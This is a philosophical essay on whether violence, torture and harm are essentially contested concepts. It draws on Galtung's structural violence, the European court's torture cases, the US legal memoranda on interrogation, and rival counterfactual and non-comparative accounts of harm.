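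But if the shared standard can't settle the dispute, the two sides may seem to be just making different choices. The philosopher John Gray argued in 1977 that any strong version of the thesis leads to a radical scepticism that probably defeats itself. If no use of "violence" is better than any other, Harris has no good reason to urge Finlay to adopt his. People who accepted Gallie's thesis would then have to regard their own arguments as pointless, although Gallie said that respectable arguments sustain these disputes.

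But Christine Swanton separates a sceptical version of the thesis from a relativist one, and the sceptical version doesn't imply that all uses are equally good. Arguments about violence rule out some definitions. Sidney Hook defined violence as the illegal use of physical coercion for personal or group ends. This implies that policemen who savagely beat a prisoner commit no violence if the law allows the beating, which is a good reason to reject the definition whether one sides with Harris or with Finlay.

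Andrew Mason, a political philosopher who defended a version of Gallie's idea in the early 1990s, distinguished the claim that both sides of a dispute are reasonable from the claim that neither is right. People may weigh complex considerations differently without being ignorant, biased or illogical, and one person may still have weighed them correctly. Harris then has a reason to keep arguing, because he may be right and Finlay may come to see that he is.

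These replies defend the thesis against charges of incoherence and relativism, but they do not show that it is true of any concept. Pennanen thinks that arguably nobody has yet shown convincingly that any concept is essentially contested. The dispute about violence fits this view. Harris and Finlay genuinely disagree, and both argue reasonably, but philosophers have argued in this way for only a few decades, and nobody has shown that they could not eventually agree about the man who lets others starve.

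### What is wrong with Galtung's concept, if it is too broad

Coady's criticism of Galtung has become harsher over the years. Australian Book Review's *Morality and Political Violence* quotes his judgment, from a 2008 book, that Galtung's views are "either muddled or mischievous". Part of his complaint is that Galtung's concept of violence is too broad. People who make this objection may be applying quite different standards.

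Galtung's critics may mean that he gets a fact wrong. Suppose that attacks are a distinct kind of thing, because an attacker aims at a particular victim and adapts to the victim's attempts to escape. This would explain why we fear attackers in a special way, and why we need police against them as well as doctors. A realist could then say that "violence" refers to attacks, and that Galtung misapplies it to other things. But this would follow only if Galtung were using the word to refer to that kind, and he seems not to have been. *Further Explorations in Defining Violence, Peace and War* (Houweling and Siccama 1980) begins by separating statements about facts from statements about language. The distinction is useful here because Galtung knew that nobody attacks the tuberculosis patient. He could be wrong about whether the patient's death was avoidable, or about whether letting people starve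 is as bad as besieging them, but neither mistake would depend on how he uses the word "violence".

Galtung's critics may instead mean that he departs from ordinary usage. Coady says that people do not normally mean unjust taxes or discriminatory housing policies by "violence," and he is clearly right. But Galtung wrote that it was not important to arrive at "the definition" of violence, and that a researcher's definition of peace may depart from common usage. The objection therefore does little to weaken his account, unless he or his readers forget the departure and assume that the ordinary condemnation of violence automatically applies to everything he calls violence.

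The more serious complaint is that Galtung's concept is unhelpful. *What is Violence* judges definitions by how well they identify the actions that politics most needs to deal with. Galtung similarly wanted a concept broad enough to include the most significant varieties of violence and specific enough to serve as a basis for action. Coady thinks Galtung's concept fails this test because it encourages people to believe that all social evils are really one problem with one solution. He points out that better gun laws might reduce violence in the United States without reducing poverty. *Violence as metaphor* adds that if we apply the word indiscriminately, we can no longer say what violence is not, and so can't specify what we want in its place.

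These objections are stronger against slogans than against Galtung's paper, which divides violence along six dimensions and treats the distinction between personal and structural violence as the basic one. The paper doesn't imply that measures against personal violence, such as gun laws, will also cure poverty. In *Structural Violence*, the philosopher Mark Vorobej argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's criticisms, and that the notion is still useful to peace researchers.

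A concept of violence that includes deaths money could have prevented is probably useful for some purposes, such as comparing how many people die from such causes in two countries. It is too broad for a police chief's purpose, because if she added those deaths to her figures for violent crime, she could no longer tell from the total whether stabbings were increasing.

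## Torture: whether a disputed threshold can have a right answer

A police chief can define violence in whatever way makes her figures useful. Judges deciding whether a state tortured its prisoners have less freedom to choose a definition, because most governments have agreed on one and promised never to practise torture. Even so, courts and officials have disagreed for half a century about how much suffering an act must cause to count as torture.

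### The definition and what depends on it

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) sets four conditions for torture. The act must cause severe pain or suffering, physical or mental. Someone must inflict it intentionally. The person must act for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing or intimidating, or for a reason based on discrimination. And a public official must inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. Pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count. A kidnapper who burns a hostage to get the code to a safe tortures him in ordinary English, but not under the treaty unless an official is involved.

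The article allows wider definitions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) points out that the 1985 Inter-American convention on torture requires no particular level of severity.

Much depends on the word "severe". States that join the UN convention must make torture a crime, must not send anyone to a country where they would be in danger of it, and may not use war or any other emergency to justify it. Article 16 also obliges them to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, but it expressly extends only a few duties to such treatment, such as training staff and investigating complaints. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, absolutely forbids both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and defines neither. A European state whose treatment of someone falls just short of torture has still broken the convention, so the threshold mostly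 affects what the treatment is called.

### Northern Ireland, 1971

In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began interning people without trial. They took twelve of the arrested men to a secret centre for "interrogation in depth", and two more in October. Interrogators made the men stand spreadeagled against a wall with their weight mainly on their fingers. They put bags over the men's heads, kept them in a room with a loud continuous hiss, stopped them sleeping and gave them little to eat or drink. The European Commission of Human Rights studied two of the men closely and found that they had spent 20 to 30 hours at the wall over four or five days. The five techniques had not themselves caused physical injury, but both men had lost weight and developed acute psychiatric symptoms.

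People who accepted most of these facts described them differently. A British committee of inquiry called the techniques physical ill-treatment but not physical brutality. The Commission unanimously called them torture, and the British government did not contest this. But in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights decided by thirteen votes to four that the techniques were not torture, and by sixteen to one that they were inhuman and degrading. The British judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, voted against even the second finding.

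The majority reasoned that the convention's drafters had wanted "torture" to attach a special stigma to deliberate treatment that causes "very serious and cruel suffering". Torture therefore differed from inhuman treatment mainly in the intensity of the suffering. The majority accepted that the techniques had caused intense suffering, but not suffering as intense as the word "torture" implies. The judges did not explain how they had measured the suffering against that threshold. They gave the same reason for not classing the beatings at Palace Barracks, another interrogation centre, as torture, although one man there had "massive" injuries and spent the next three weeks in a prison hospital.

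Judge Evrigenis thought this concept of torture too limited. He argued that the drafters had added inhuman treatment to the ban to broaden its protection, and that the majority had used the addition to narrow the concept of torture. He also thought that modern torturers aim to break down a prisoner's personality and can do it without much physical pain. Judge Matscher disagreed with the majority about which feature of torture matters most. He thought torture was the systematic, calculated and prolonged use of suffering, usually to break someone's will, and that the more refined the method, the less acute the pain has to be to count as torture. On this view, a brutal assault might hurt more than the five techniques and still not be torture.

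### A threshold that moves

French police arrested Ahmed Selmouni in November 1991 on suspicion of drug trafficking. Over several days of questioning, they punched and kicked him until bruises covered almost his whole body. They dragged him by the hair, made him run down a corridor while officers tripped him, urinated on him and threatened him with a blowlamp. In *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights used the UN definition of torture and quickly found intention, purpose and official involvement. The remaining question was whether his suffering was severe enough. France cited the Irish case to argue that such treatment was not torture.

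The court replied that the convention is a "living instrument", and that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading might count as torture in future. It said that the protection of human rights requires an "increasingly high standard", and it found that the police had tortured Selmouni. (A higher standard of protection here means a lower threshold of suffering.)

This could be an admission that the court drew the line in the wrong place in 1978, or a statement that the line has moved since. The court's words fit the second reading better. But if the line simply follows what Europeans demand of their governments, it could also move back. By the same reasoning, if a terrorist campaign made Europeans more tolerant of beatings in police cells, judges would have to raise the threshold again, and the court surely did not mean that. It seems to have thought the change since 1978 was an improvement.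 A realist can easily explain that, since she thinks people had come to see more clearly how bad such treatment is.

The Irish government later asked the court to change its 1978 judgment, relying on documents from British archives, many of which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ had publicised in 2014. A psychiatrist, Dr L., had told the Commission that the effects of the five techniques were minor. The documents showed that he had found serious symptoms in other prisoners. One of them had heart trouble before he was interrogated. In June 1975 Dr L. attributed the man's psychiatric symptoms to the interrogation, and the man died within days.

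In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights refused the request by six votes to one. It doubted the documents proved that Dr L. had misled anyone, partly because he wrote that report after he had testified. More importantly, the 1978 judges had not mentioned long-term effects in their reasoning, so nobody could show they would have decided differently. The court also refused to apply *Selmouni*, because revision can correct a mistake of fact but cannot apply later case-law. Judge O'Leary dissented, arguing that the majority had read the original judgment too narrowly. According to the law blog obiterj (2018), a panel of judges then declined to send the case to the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation.

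Amnesty International (2018) rightly stressed that the refusal does not imply that the five techniques fall short of torture as the law now defines it. Three years later, British judges came close to deciding that the techniques meet that definition. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Margaret McQuillan for Judicial Review* (2021) concerned, among other things, whether the police had to investigate who had authorised the techniques. The judges thought people would probably call the treatment torture today, "applying the standards of 2021", as RTÉ (2021) reported. But they also called those standards "strictly irrelevant" to one of the legal tests they had to apply, in a passage quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *One date to rule them all* (2022).

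The claim that the fourteen men were not tortured by "the standards of 1978" is coherent as a statement about law, because a court may have good reasons to judge a government by the case-law of the time. But it does not settle whether interrogators tortured the men in 1971. Nor is it clear that those standards supported only one answer, since the whole Commission had already called the techniques torture. Anyone who makes the claim is choosing the view of thirteen judges over that of the Commission and four other judges.

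### The American memoranda

The United States made torture abroad a crime to carry out the UN convention. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on what the law permits, interpreted the word "severe" in that statute. It said physical pain had to be "equivalent in intensity to the pain accompanying serious physical injury", such as organ failure, the impairment of a bodily function or death. Purely mental suffering had to result in significant and lasting psychological harm. Treatment could be cruel, inhuman or degrading without reaching this level. In a companion opinion the office added that inflicting severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective", so an interrogator who knew he was causing agony but wanted only information might not be guilty of torture. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the office also thought necessity or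 self-defence could justify an interrogator who broke the statute, although the UN convention allows no exceptions.

The office had borrowed its comparison with organ failure from laws on health benefits. Those laws list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency, such as one that threatens an organ. They do not imply that pain is severe only when it is as bad as the pain of organ failure. Kidneys can fail almost painlessly, and passing a kidney stone can be agonizing even when no organ is failing. The 2002 test was therefore too narrow by the standard the office claimed to apply, the ordinary meaning of "severe".

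In June 2004 someone leaked the memorandum to the press, and in December the Office of Legal Counsel (2004) replaced it. The new opinion rejected the comparison with organ failure and denied that pain must be "excruciating or agonizing" to be severe. It also distinguished severe physical suffering from severe physical pain, so ordeals such as extreme exhaustion could count as torture. Yet according to an archive's summary of the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), the office did not believe that the new test would have changed its earlier conclusions. Those conclusions included the approval of waterboarding, in which interrogators strap a man down and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning. The office approved waterboarding again in May 2005.

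So the office had a much wider definition of torture in 2005 than in 2002 but applied the word to hardly anything more. Someone who objects that its concept of torture was too narrow should say whether she means the written definition or the way officials applied it, because the 2004 wording may have been adequate.

*The Five Techniques*, by the British human rights charity EachOther, traces some of this back to the Strasbourg judges of 1978. It argues that by separating torture from inhuman treatment, they let governments describe abuse as "less than torture", and it notes that the American memoranda cited the five techniques. The judges had meant the word "torture" to carry a special stigma, which governments could use the distinction to avoid.

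### Intensity, duration and Väyrynen's account

Judges find severity hard to assess partly because it involves several factors. In both the Irish and the French case, the European court said that severity depends on how long the treatment lasts, on its physical and mental effects, and sometimes on the victim's sex, age and health. "Severe", like Väyrynen's main example, "painful", combines intensity and duration, which people can weigh differently.

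Suppose we rate the intensity *I* and the duration *D* of an ordeal from 0 to 10, and let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to intensity. One simple measure of painfulness is then

*P* = *wI* + (1 − *w*)*D*.

Here are two ordeals under two weightings:

| Ordeal | Intensity | Duration | *P* if *w* = 0.7 | *P* if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling oneself drown, several times in an hour | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
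| Standing against a wall for most of a day | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Someone who cares mainly about intensity ranks the drowning as more painful than the wall, and someone who cares mainly about duration reverses the order. The ranking flips at *w* = 7/12 (about 0.58). If pain counts as severe at 6 points or more, only the drowning is severe on the first weighting and only the wall on the second.

People can also disagree about the threshold while agreeing on the weights. With a threshold of 4 both ordeals are severe on either weighting, and with a threshold of 8 neither is. In *Selmouni* the court seems to have lowered the threshold, whereas Matscher wanted to add a dimension, the systematic character of the treatment, and let it make up for a lower intensity. (The formula is too crude for real use, since it gives points to a long day without any pain. Replacing it would give people something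 else to disagree about.)

The meaning of "painful" doesn't fix *w*, but people can still have reasons to choose one value over another. Väyrynen imagines one ailment with short peaks of intense pain and another with slightly milder pain that never stops. A doctor might call the second more painful because chronic pain disables the patient more. If the hospital is short of painkillers, her choice of weighting could decide who gets them.

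Gallie suspected that only evaluative concepts would have the structure he described, and Väyrynen offers "painful" as a counterexample. Someone who denies that pain is bad may well be mistaken, but he has not misunderstood the word. One might object that the hospital dispute is worth having only because we value the patients' comfort. Väyrynen replies that values can explain why a dispute matters, and even help settle it, without being part of the word's meaning. If he is right, people would disagree about the threshold of "severe pain" even if nobody had ever banned or condemned anything for causing it, so their disagreement is weak evidence that torture is a matter of opinion.

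Suppose two lawyers know everything about waterboarding and disagree about whether it is torture. They may be having any of the four kinds of dispute that Väyrynen separates, or several at once:

1. What the content of the word is or should be in the present context. Both take torture to involve severe pain, but one thinks that in a discussion of interrogation a few minutes of terror should weigh as much as a day of discomfort.
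2. What the word means or should mean in the first place. One thinks that only officials can torture, while the other would also apply the word to kidnappers.
3. What the property that the word stands for consists in. One thinks that torture is, at bottom, the infliction of extreme pain, while the other thinks it is the use of suffering to break a person's will.
4. Which features of an act make it torture. They agree on what torture is, but one points to the panic of drowning and the other to the fact that interrogators repeat it until the prisoner talks.

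Philosophers have usually taken disputes about contested concepts to be of the third or fourth kind. Väyrynen argues that many are of the first kind, and that people often settle these by negotiation. If one cook says a curry is spicy and another says it isn't, they may be deciding how hot the curry should be, and the second cook can add more chillies. Because such different disputes can all have the features Gallie described, Väyrynen doubts that essential contestability is a single phenomenon.

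However, even if two people discussing international development negotiate a standard that counts anyone with a thousand dollars to spare as rich, outsiders can still criticise it. Similarly, the lawyers who wrote the 2002 memorandum may have fully agreed on what "severe" meant, but their definition was still open to criticism.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell developed the idea of metalinguistic negotiation in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), and waterboarding is one of their examples. Suppose a campaigner uses "torture" as the UN convention defines it, and an official uses it as the 2002 memorandum does. She says waterboarding is torture and he says it is not. If each means something different by the word, both statements may be true, yet the two plainly disagree. On Plunkett and Sundell's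 account, they disagree about how people should use the word. The question is worth arguing about because soldiers must refuse to do what counts as torture, courts punish it, and most people think a decent government never does it.

Some decisions about torture are decisions about a word. In 1977 Merlyn Rees, then the British Home Secretary, wrote to the prime minister about ministers' decision to use "methods of torture" in Northern Ireland. He later acknowledged that it would have been better to write "interrogation in depth". UK Human Rights Blog concludes from the 2021 judgment that Rees had not changed his mind about whether the techniques were torture, but was worried about the repercussions of using the word. The *New York Times* avoided calling waterboarding torture in its own voice for years, until its editors decided to do so in 2014, though they had not just learned anything important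 about the practice.

But the campaigner will probably protest that she is arguing about what interrogators do to prisoners, not about a word. If she learned that the official used a narrower definition, she wouldn't conclude that he was right. Plunkett and Sundell answer in a later paper, *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021), that people can be good at disagreeing without being good at saying what kind of disagreement they are having, much as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. They also deny that a dispute about how to use a word has to be trivial.

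This is a fair answer to the protest, but it leaves out the campaigner's belief that the official said something false. The campaigner seems to be right in this case. The lawyers of 2002 claimed to report what an existing statute meant, not to propose a new use for "torture", so they could not choose what its words meant, and their claim could be wrong. Metalinguistic negotiation describes the newspaper's decision better than it describes a dispute about a law.

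### Dworkin's interpretive concepts

Ronald Dworkin thought that people can share a concept without sharing a definition. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he distinguished interpretive concepts from concepts such as "bachelor", which people share only if they apply roughly the same test. People share an interpretive concept if they take part in a practice that gives it a role, such as forbidding torture, and treat its correct use as depending on whatever best justifies that role. On his view, the campaigner and the official share the concept of torture, and at least one of them has misinterpreted it.

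In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin set two tests for interpreting a practice. An interpretation must fit the practice well enough to count as an interpretation of it, and among those that fit, the best is the one that shows the practice in its best moral light. One interpretation of the ban on torture is that it exists to spare people extreme pain, in which case the judges of 1978 were right to look mainly at intensity. Another is that it exists to stop officials from using a prisoner's own body and mind to break his will, in which case the five techniques look like torture even if each hour of wall-standing was bearable.

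The second interpretation seems to fit the UN definition better. If the definition aimed only to prevent pain, it would be hard to see why it requires that the pain have a purpose and that an official be involved. The word "severe" supports the first interpretation, but it also fits the second, since it usually takes severe suffering to break someone's will.

Dworkin's view also gives a better account of *Selmouni* than the court did. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but if his daughter later convinces him that something he used to do was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. Similarly, the governments that signed the European Convention in 1950 banned torture, not just what people then considered torture. The court could therefore have held that its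 judges misapplied the ban in 1978, without supposing that the threshold moves.

In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), a response to the 2002 memorandum, Jeremy Waldron argues that the ban on torture is an archetype, meaning a rule that stands for the spirit of a whole area of law. Here the spirit is that the law may be forceful but does not rule people by brutality and terror. Waldron argues that other rules, such as those against forced confessions and police beatings, draw some of their authority from the ban, so officials who narrow it to allow one technique weaken those rules too.

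Waldron also thinks it is often wrong to ask for a precise threshold. A driver may reasonably want to know the exact speed limit, because there is nothing wrong with driving just below it. But a husband who asks exactly how hard he may push his wife before it counts as domestic violence should not be pushing her at all. Waldron compares interrogators who ask how much pain they may inflict to this husband. He counts it as an advantage if the vagueness of "severe" frightens them into staying well away from the line.

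Police may lawfully question a suspect who wants to sleep, so someone has to decide for how long, and an officer who could go to prison for a wrong guess deserves a clear rule. Officials can write one without defining torture. In 1972, six years before the Strasbourg judgment, the British government issued directives that forbade the five techniques by name, singly or in combination.

Critics of Dworkin object that his word "best" presupposes the values in dispute. A minister who cares most about preventing bombings will think the ban on torture looks best if it covers only extreme pain, while Waldron will think it looks best as a ban on brutality. Each can show that his interpretation is best by his own values. The critics say that without a neutral standard for choosing between them, Dworkin's answer only reflects his own preferences.

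Dworkin accepted that there is no neutral standpoint, but he denied that this favours the sceptic. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996) he argued that anyone who says that neither interpretation is better is also making a moral claim, and has to defend it with moral arguments rather than adopt it by default when other arguments are inconclusive. A judge who has heard both sides and is still uncertain whether the five techniques were torture has no more reason to conclude that the question has no answer than a doctor who can't diagnose a patient has to conclude that the patient has no disease. Dworkin also saw no harm in defending some values by appealing to others, provided that they support each other and that we have sincerely tested them.

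A more practical objection to Dworkin is that institutions need thresholds whether or not there is a truth about them. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, advises medical teachers, who have to pass or fail trainees for professionalism, to treat thresholds as "defensible commitments, not discovered truths". Dworkin could ask what makes a commitment defensible. If some thresholds have better arguments than others, some answers are better than others, and he claims little more than that.

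His reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that every question about torture has a best answer. Dworkin allowed that two answers might tie, although he expected ties to be rare in a developed legal system. An argument about the purpose of the ban might show that duration deserves considerable weight, because it takes time to wear a prisoner down, but it could hardly show that *w* should be 0.31 rather than 0.32. So there may be a right answer about whether the men at the wall, who were there for more than 20 hours, were tortured, but none about the exact minute at which their treatment became torture.

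## Harm: whether the definitions converge on one boundary

Abuse, violence and torture are ways of harming people, so it might help to know what harm is. Philosophers have been trying to define it since at least the 1980s. They know one another's examples and have little to gain from any particular answer, so if harm has a fixed boundary, their definitions should be converging on it. They still disagree about which definition is right, but they agree about many cases, including some that their own definitions misclassify.

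### The main definitions

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests in order to work out which conduct the state may punish. On this definition, an act harms a person if it sets back her interests and wrongs her by violating her rights without justification or excuse. Either can happen without the other. A storm that flattens a farmer's barn sets back his interests but wrongs nobody. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. Beth probably wrongs Adam, but it is hard to say which of his interests she has set back.

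In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) points out that Feinberg's legal definition rests on a broader conception of harm. She thinks a storm can harm someone in the same sense that an attacker can. Most of the later debate is about this broader concept, which does not require a wrong. But defining harm as a setback requires saying what the victim is set back from.

The most popular answer is the counterfactual comparative account, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, state it, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. Let *W* be how well off she is, taking her life as a whole, and *W*₀ how well off she would have been without the event. The size of the harm is then

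*H* = *W*₀ − *W*,

and the event harms her if *H* is greater than zero. A simpler historical account compares her with how she was before the event.

On non-comparative accounts, an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, whatever her state was before or would have been otherwise. Elizabeth Harman counts a state as bad if it is worse in some respect than life in a healthy body, so burns, diseases, deformities and early death all count. Shiffrin objects that this is too narrow because many harms do not affect health, and she doubts that it captures what is harmful about rape. She suggests that harms are conditions that put a person's will seriously at odds with her circumstances.

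One of Shiffrin's reasons for avoiding comparisons is that harming people seems much worse than failing to benefit them. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, illustrate another with numbers. On the counterfactual account, an event harms a man if it leaves his welfare at 421 when it would have been 422. An event benefits a woman if it leaves her welfare at 0 when it would have been −5, although she ends up far worse off than he does.

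In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man gives away gold by dropping bricks of it from a balloon, and one breaks a stranger's arm. Suppose the stranger's welfare was 50, the broken arm lowers it by 10 and the gold raises it by 20. He ends up at 60, so on the counterfactual account the brick does not harm him on balance. Shiffrin thinks it does, and that the stranger may demand compensation. Feinberg had argued that a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out does not harm him, because the rescue outweighs the injury. Shiffrin replies that the rescuer was preventing a greater harm, whereas the man in the balloon was only handing out a benefit. But some of our sympathy for the stranger may come from the fact that the man in the balloon also risked killing someone, which we would object to even if every brick had missed.

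### The broken nose and the golf clubs

Suppose a man in a bar has a welfare of 60. An attacker breaks his nose, which lowers his welfare to 40. A second man was about to break it just as badly and held back only because the first had already done so. Without the first attack, the victim's welfare would still have fallen to 40, so *H* = 40 − 40 = 0, and on the counterfactual account the first attacker did not harm him.

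Philosophers call this the preemption problem. Almost nobody accepts the result, which would let an attacker make an assault harmless by bringing a friend who would otherwise have committed it. Shiffrin likewise says that killing an innocent person is harmful and wrong even if someone else would have killed her immediately afterwards.

Ben Bradley's golf club example raises the opposite problem. Hanna (2016) discusses a version of it in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, in which Batman buys a set of clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Robin's well-being is 50 and the clubs would have raised it to 60, then *H* = 10, so keeping them counts as harming Robin. Bradley thinks that Batman merely fails to benefit him.

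In the table below, the three numbers are the person's welfare before the event, after it, and as it would have been if the event had not happened. The last column assumes that Feinberg's setbacks are setbacks on the counterfactual account. The cases of the mother and the admirer come from Johansson and Risberg, with numbers added.

| Event | Welfare | Historical | Counterfactual | Non-comparative | Wrongful setback |
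|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker breaks a man's nose just before a second attacker would have | 60, 40, 40 | Harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | 50, 50, 60 | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| A mother secretly gives her recovering son a drug that makes his illness chronic | 30, 30, 80 | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| An admirer gives a very sick man a pill that leaves him slightly ill, while others wait to give him the same pill | −80, −10, −10 | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
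| A falling gold brick breaks a stranger's arm | 50, 60, 50 | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |

No two columns are the same. The historical account gets the nose and the clubs right but implies that the mother does no harm. Feinberg's extra condition correctly excludes the clubs, since Robin has no right to a present. But the condition can only exclude cases, so it can't count the broken nose as harm if the counterfactual test doesn't.

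The non-comparative account handles the earlier cases well but has trouble with the admirer. His pill causes the sick man to be at −10, which is a bad state though much better than his previous one, so the account implies that the admirer harms him. A defender could reply that the illness causes the remaining symptoms and the pill only removes the others. If "bad state" means something intrinsically bad, such as pain, the account also implies that killing someone painlessly does not harm him. Harman avoids this by putting early death on her list, but it is then less clear what its items have in common.

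Johansson and Risberg describe a variation in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one. Robin's well-being rises from 50 to 70, but it would have risen to 75. The counterfactual account therefore implies that Batman harms Robin by 5 points, even though the gift is generous. Klocksiem's *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats failures to benefit as one of the most serious challenges to the account.

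The account also causes trouble when one uses it to make decisions. In a case that Johansson and Risberg take from Erik Carlson, Batman can press one of four buttons. Say that they would leave him with a well-being of 100, 95, 10 and 5. Suppose also that if he pressed the second, then if he hadn't, he would have pressed the first, and that if he pressed the third, then if he hadn't, he would have pressed the fourth. On this account, pressing the second button harms him by 5 points and pressing the third benefits him by 5. Most of us think that a person has some reason to choose an option that wouldn't harm him over one that would. Batman would then have some reason to prefer 10 to 95, which is absurd. Carlson concludes in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* that the account cannot explain why harm matters to our choices.

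### Attempts to repair the counterfactual account

Immerman argues in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that you harm someone if you leave him worse off than if you had done nothing to him. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, which leaves Batman's well-being at 40. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both eyes and left it at 20, though he could have walked away and left it at 60. On the standard account, the Joker doesn't harm Batman, because Batman's well-being would otherwise have been 20. On Immerman's account he does, because it would have been 60 if the Joker had done nothing to him.

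It is less clear how this helps with the case of the man in the bar. If the first attacker had done nothing to him, the second would still have hit him. It also matters what counts as doing nothing, and *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) notes that Immerman does not commit to a specific reading. In one sense, a mother who never feeds her baby does nothing to him, yet she surely harms him.

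Neil Feit instead allows several events to harm a person together when none of them does so alone. If neither man had been ready to throw a punch, the victim would be at 60, so together they left him 20 points worse off. This gets the total right, but the second man never touched him, and it still seems that the first harmed him without any help.

Other philosophers hold that an event harms someone if it causes a state that she would be better off not being in. The punch causes a broken nose, and the victim would be better off without one, so the punch counts as a harm despite the second attacker. However, Robin would also be better off not being in the state of owning merely very good clubs, because he would then own the better ones. Johansson and Risberg point out that the generous present therefore still counts as a harm.

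Recent work questions whether the counterfactual account succeeds even in simple cases. Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been (his article is summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, 2026). In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) describe one way this could happen. If physical processes involve chance, the man's evening could have gone in countless ways without the punch, including a few in which a bus runs him over on the way home. They argue that, on the standard approach to counterfactuals, this makes it indeterminate whether any event is terribly harmful or highly beneficial. A defender of the counterfactual account can avoid this conclusion only by adopting a theory that ignores such freakish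 outcomes.

Alastair Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from the trouble with comparisons. He thinks that whether an act can truthfully be called harmful depends on the alternative that speakers have in mind. Giving Robin the second-best clubs harms him compared with giving him the best ones and benefits him compared with giving him none, and there is no further fact about whether it harms him. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends the standard account against this view. One of his objections is that Norcross must allow a person to say that an act was not a harming, even though he spoke truthfully when he called it one yesterday. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) agrees that his view is strange and acknowledges that it is not widely accepted.

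Johansson and Risberg also reject Norcross's view. A man of 190 centimetres is tall among his colleagues and may not be tall among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is harmful even when the conversation is about deaths. This shows that an event can count as harmful without reaching a severity threshold that varies with the conversation. This argument does not really answer Norcross, who is concerned with what would have happened instead of the bite.

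### Whether to give up the concept

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" that deserved to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He set several tests for a theory of harm and thought that every existing account failed. A theory must fit the data, for example, so it must not imply that killing people is normally harmless to them. It should also explain what all harms have in common. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, counts seven tests and finds five of them unobjectionable.

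He meant that moral theorists should state our reasons to avoid hurting people without using the word "harm", not that we have no such reasons. This is easier than it sounds. For example, we can say that Robin is 10 points worse off than he would have been, that he is no worse off than before, that he is not in a bad state, and that he had no right to the clubs. Someone who knows all this can ask whether Batman should have given Robin the clubs, and it is hard to see what she would learn from also being told whether Batman harmed him.

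Bradley also suspected that our judgments about harm are "muddied by moralizing", because we are more likely to call an act harmful if we already think it wrong. Johansson and Risberg reply that this should encourage people who want a definition, since a definition does not have to fit any judgments that moral disapproval distorts.

Bradley's critics have also questioned whether bad definitions show that the concept itself is bad. In *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, Folland (2025) examines several grounds for scepticism, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant. Folland argues that none of them is a good reason to avoid using the concept.

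A pluralist might instead reply to Bradley that no single account covers everything because there are several kinds of harm. Charlotte Unruh, who developed a new account of harm in her thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), has defended a hybrid account on which people suffer harm either by becoming worse off than they were or by being badly off. This would count the man with the broken nose and the boy whose mother keeps him ill as harmed, but not Robin. Bradley could fairly answer that a list of kinds is what he meant by a jumble. The pluralist then has to explain why both kinds should be called harm, perhaps because we have similar reasons to prevent them.

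Johansson and Risberg think one definition of harm is enough. On their account, an event harms someone if it adversely affects her well-being. It can do so by causing something bad, by preventing something good, or by being part of what is bad without causing anything. If Robin badly wants not to wear synthetic fabrics and wears them anyway, his wearing them may harm him simply because it is what he wanted to avoid. They compare harm with murder, which is one thing even though people commit it in many ways, such as poisoning someone or pushing them out of an aeroplane. Thieme (2025), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, also thinks philosophers have neglected relations other than causation, and defends a new account built around them. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a more traditional, causal account with a historical baseline.

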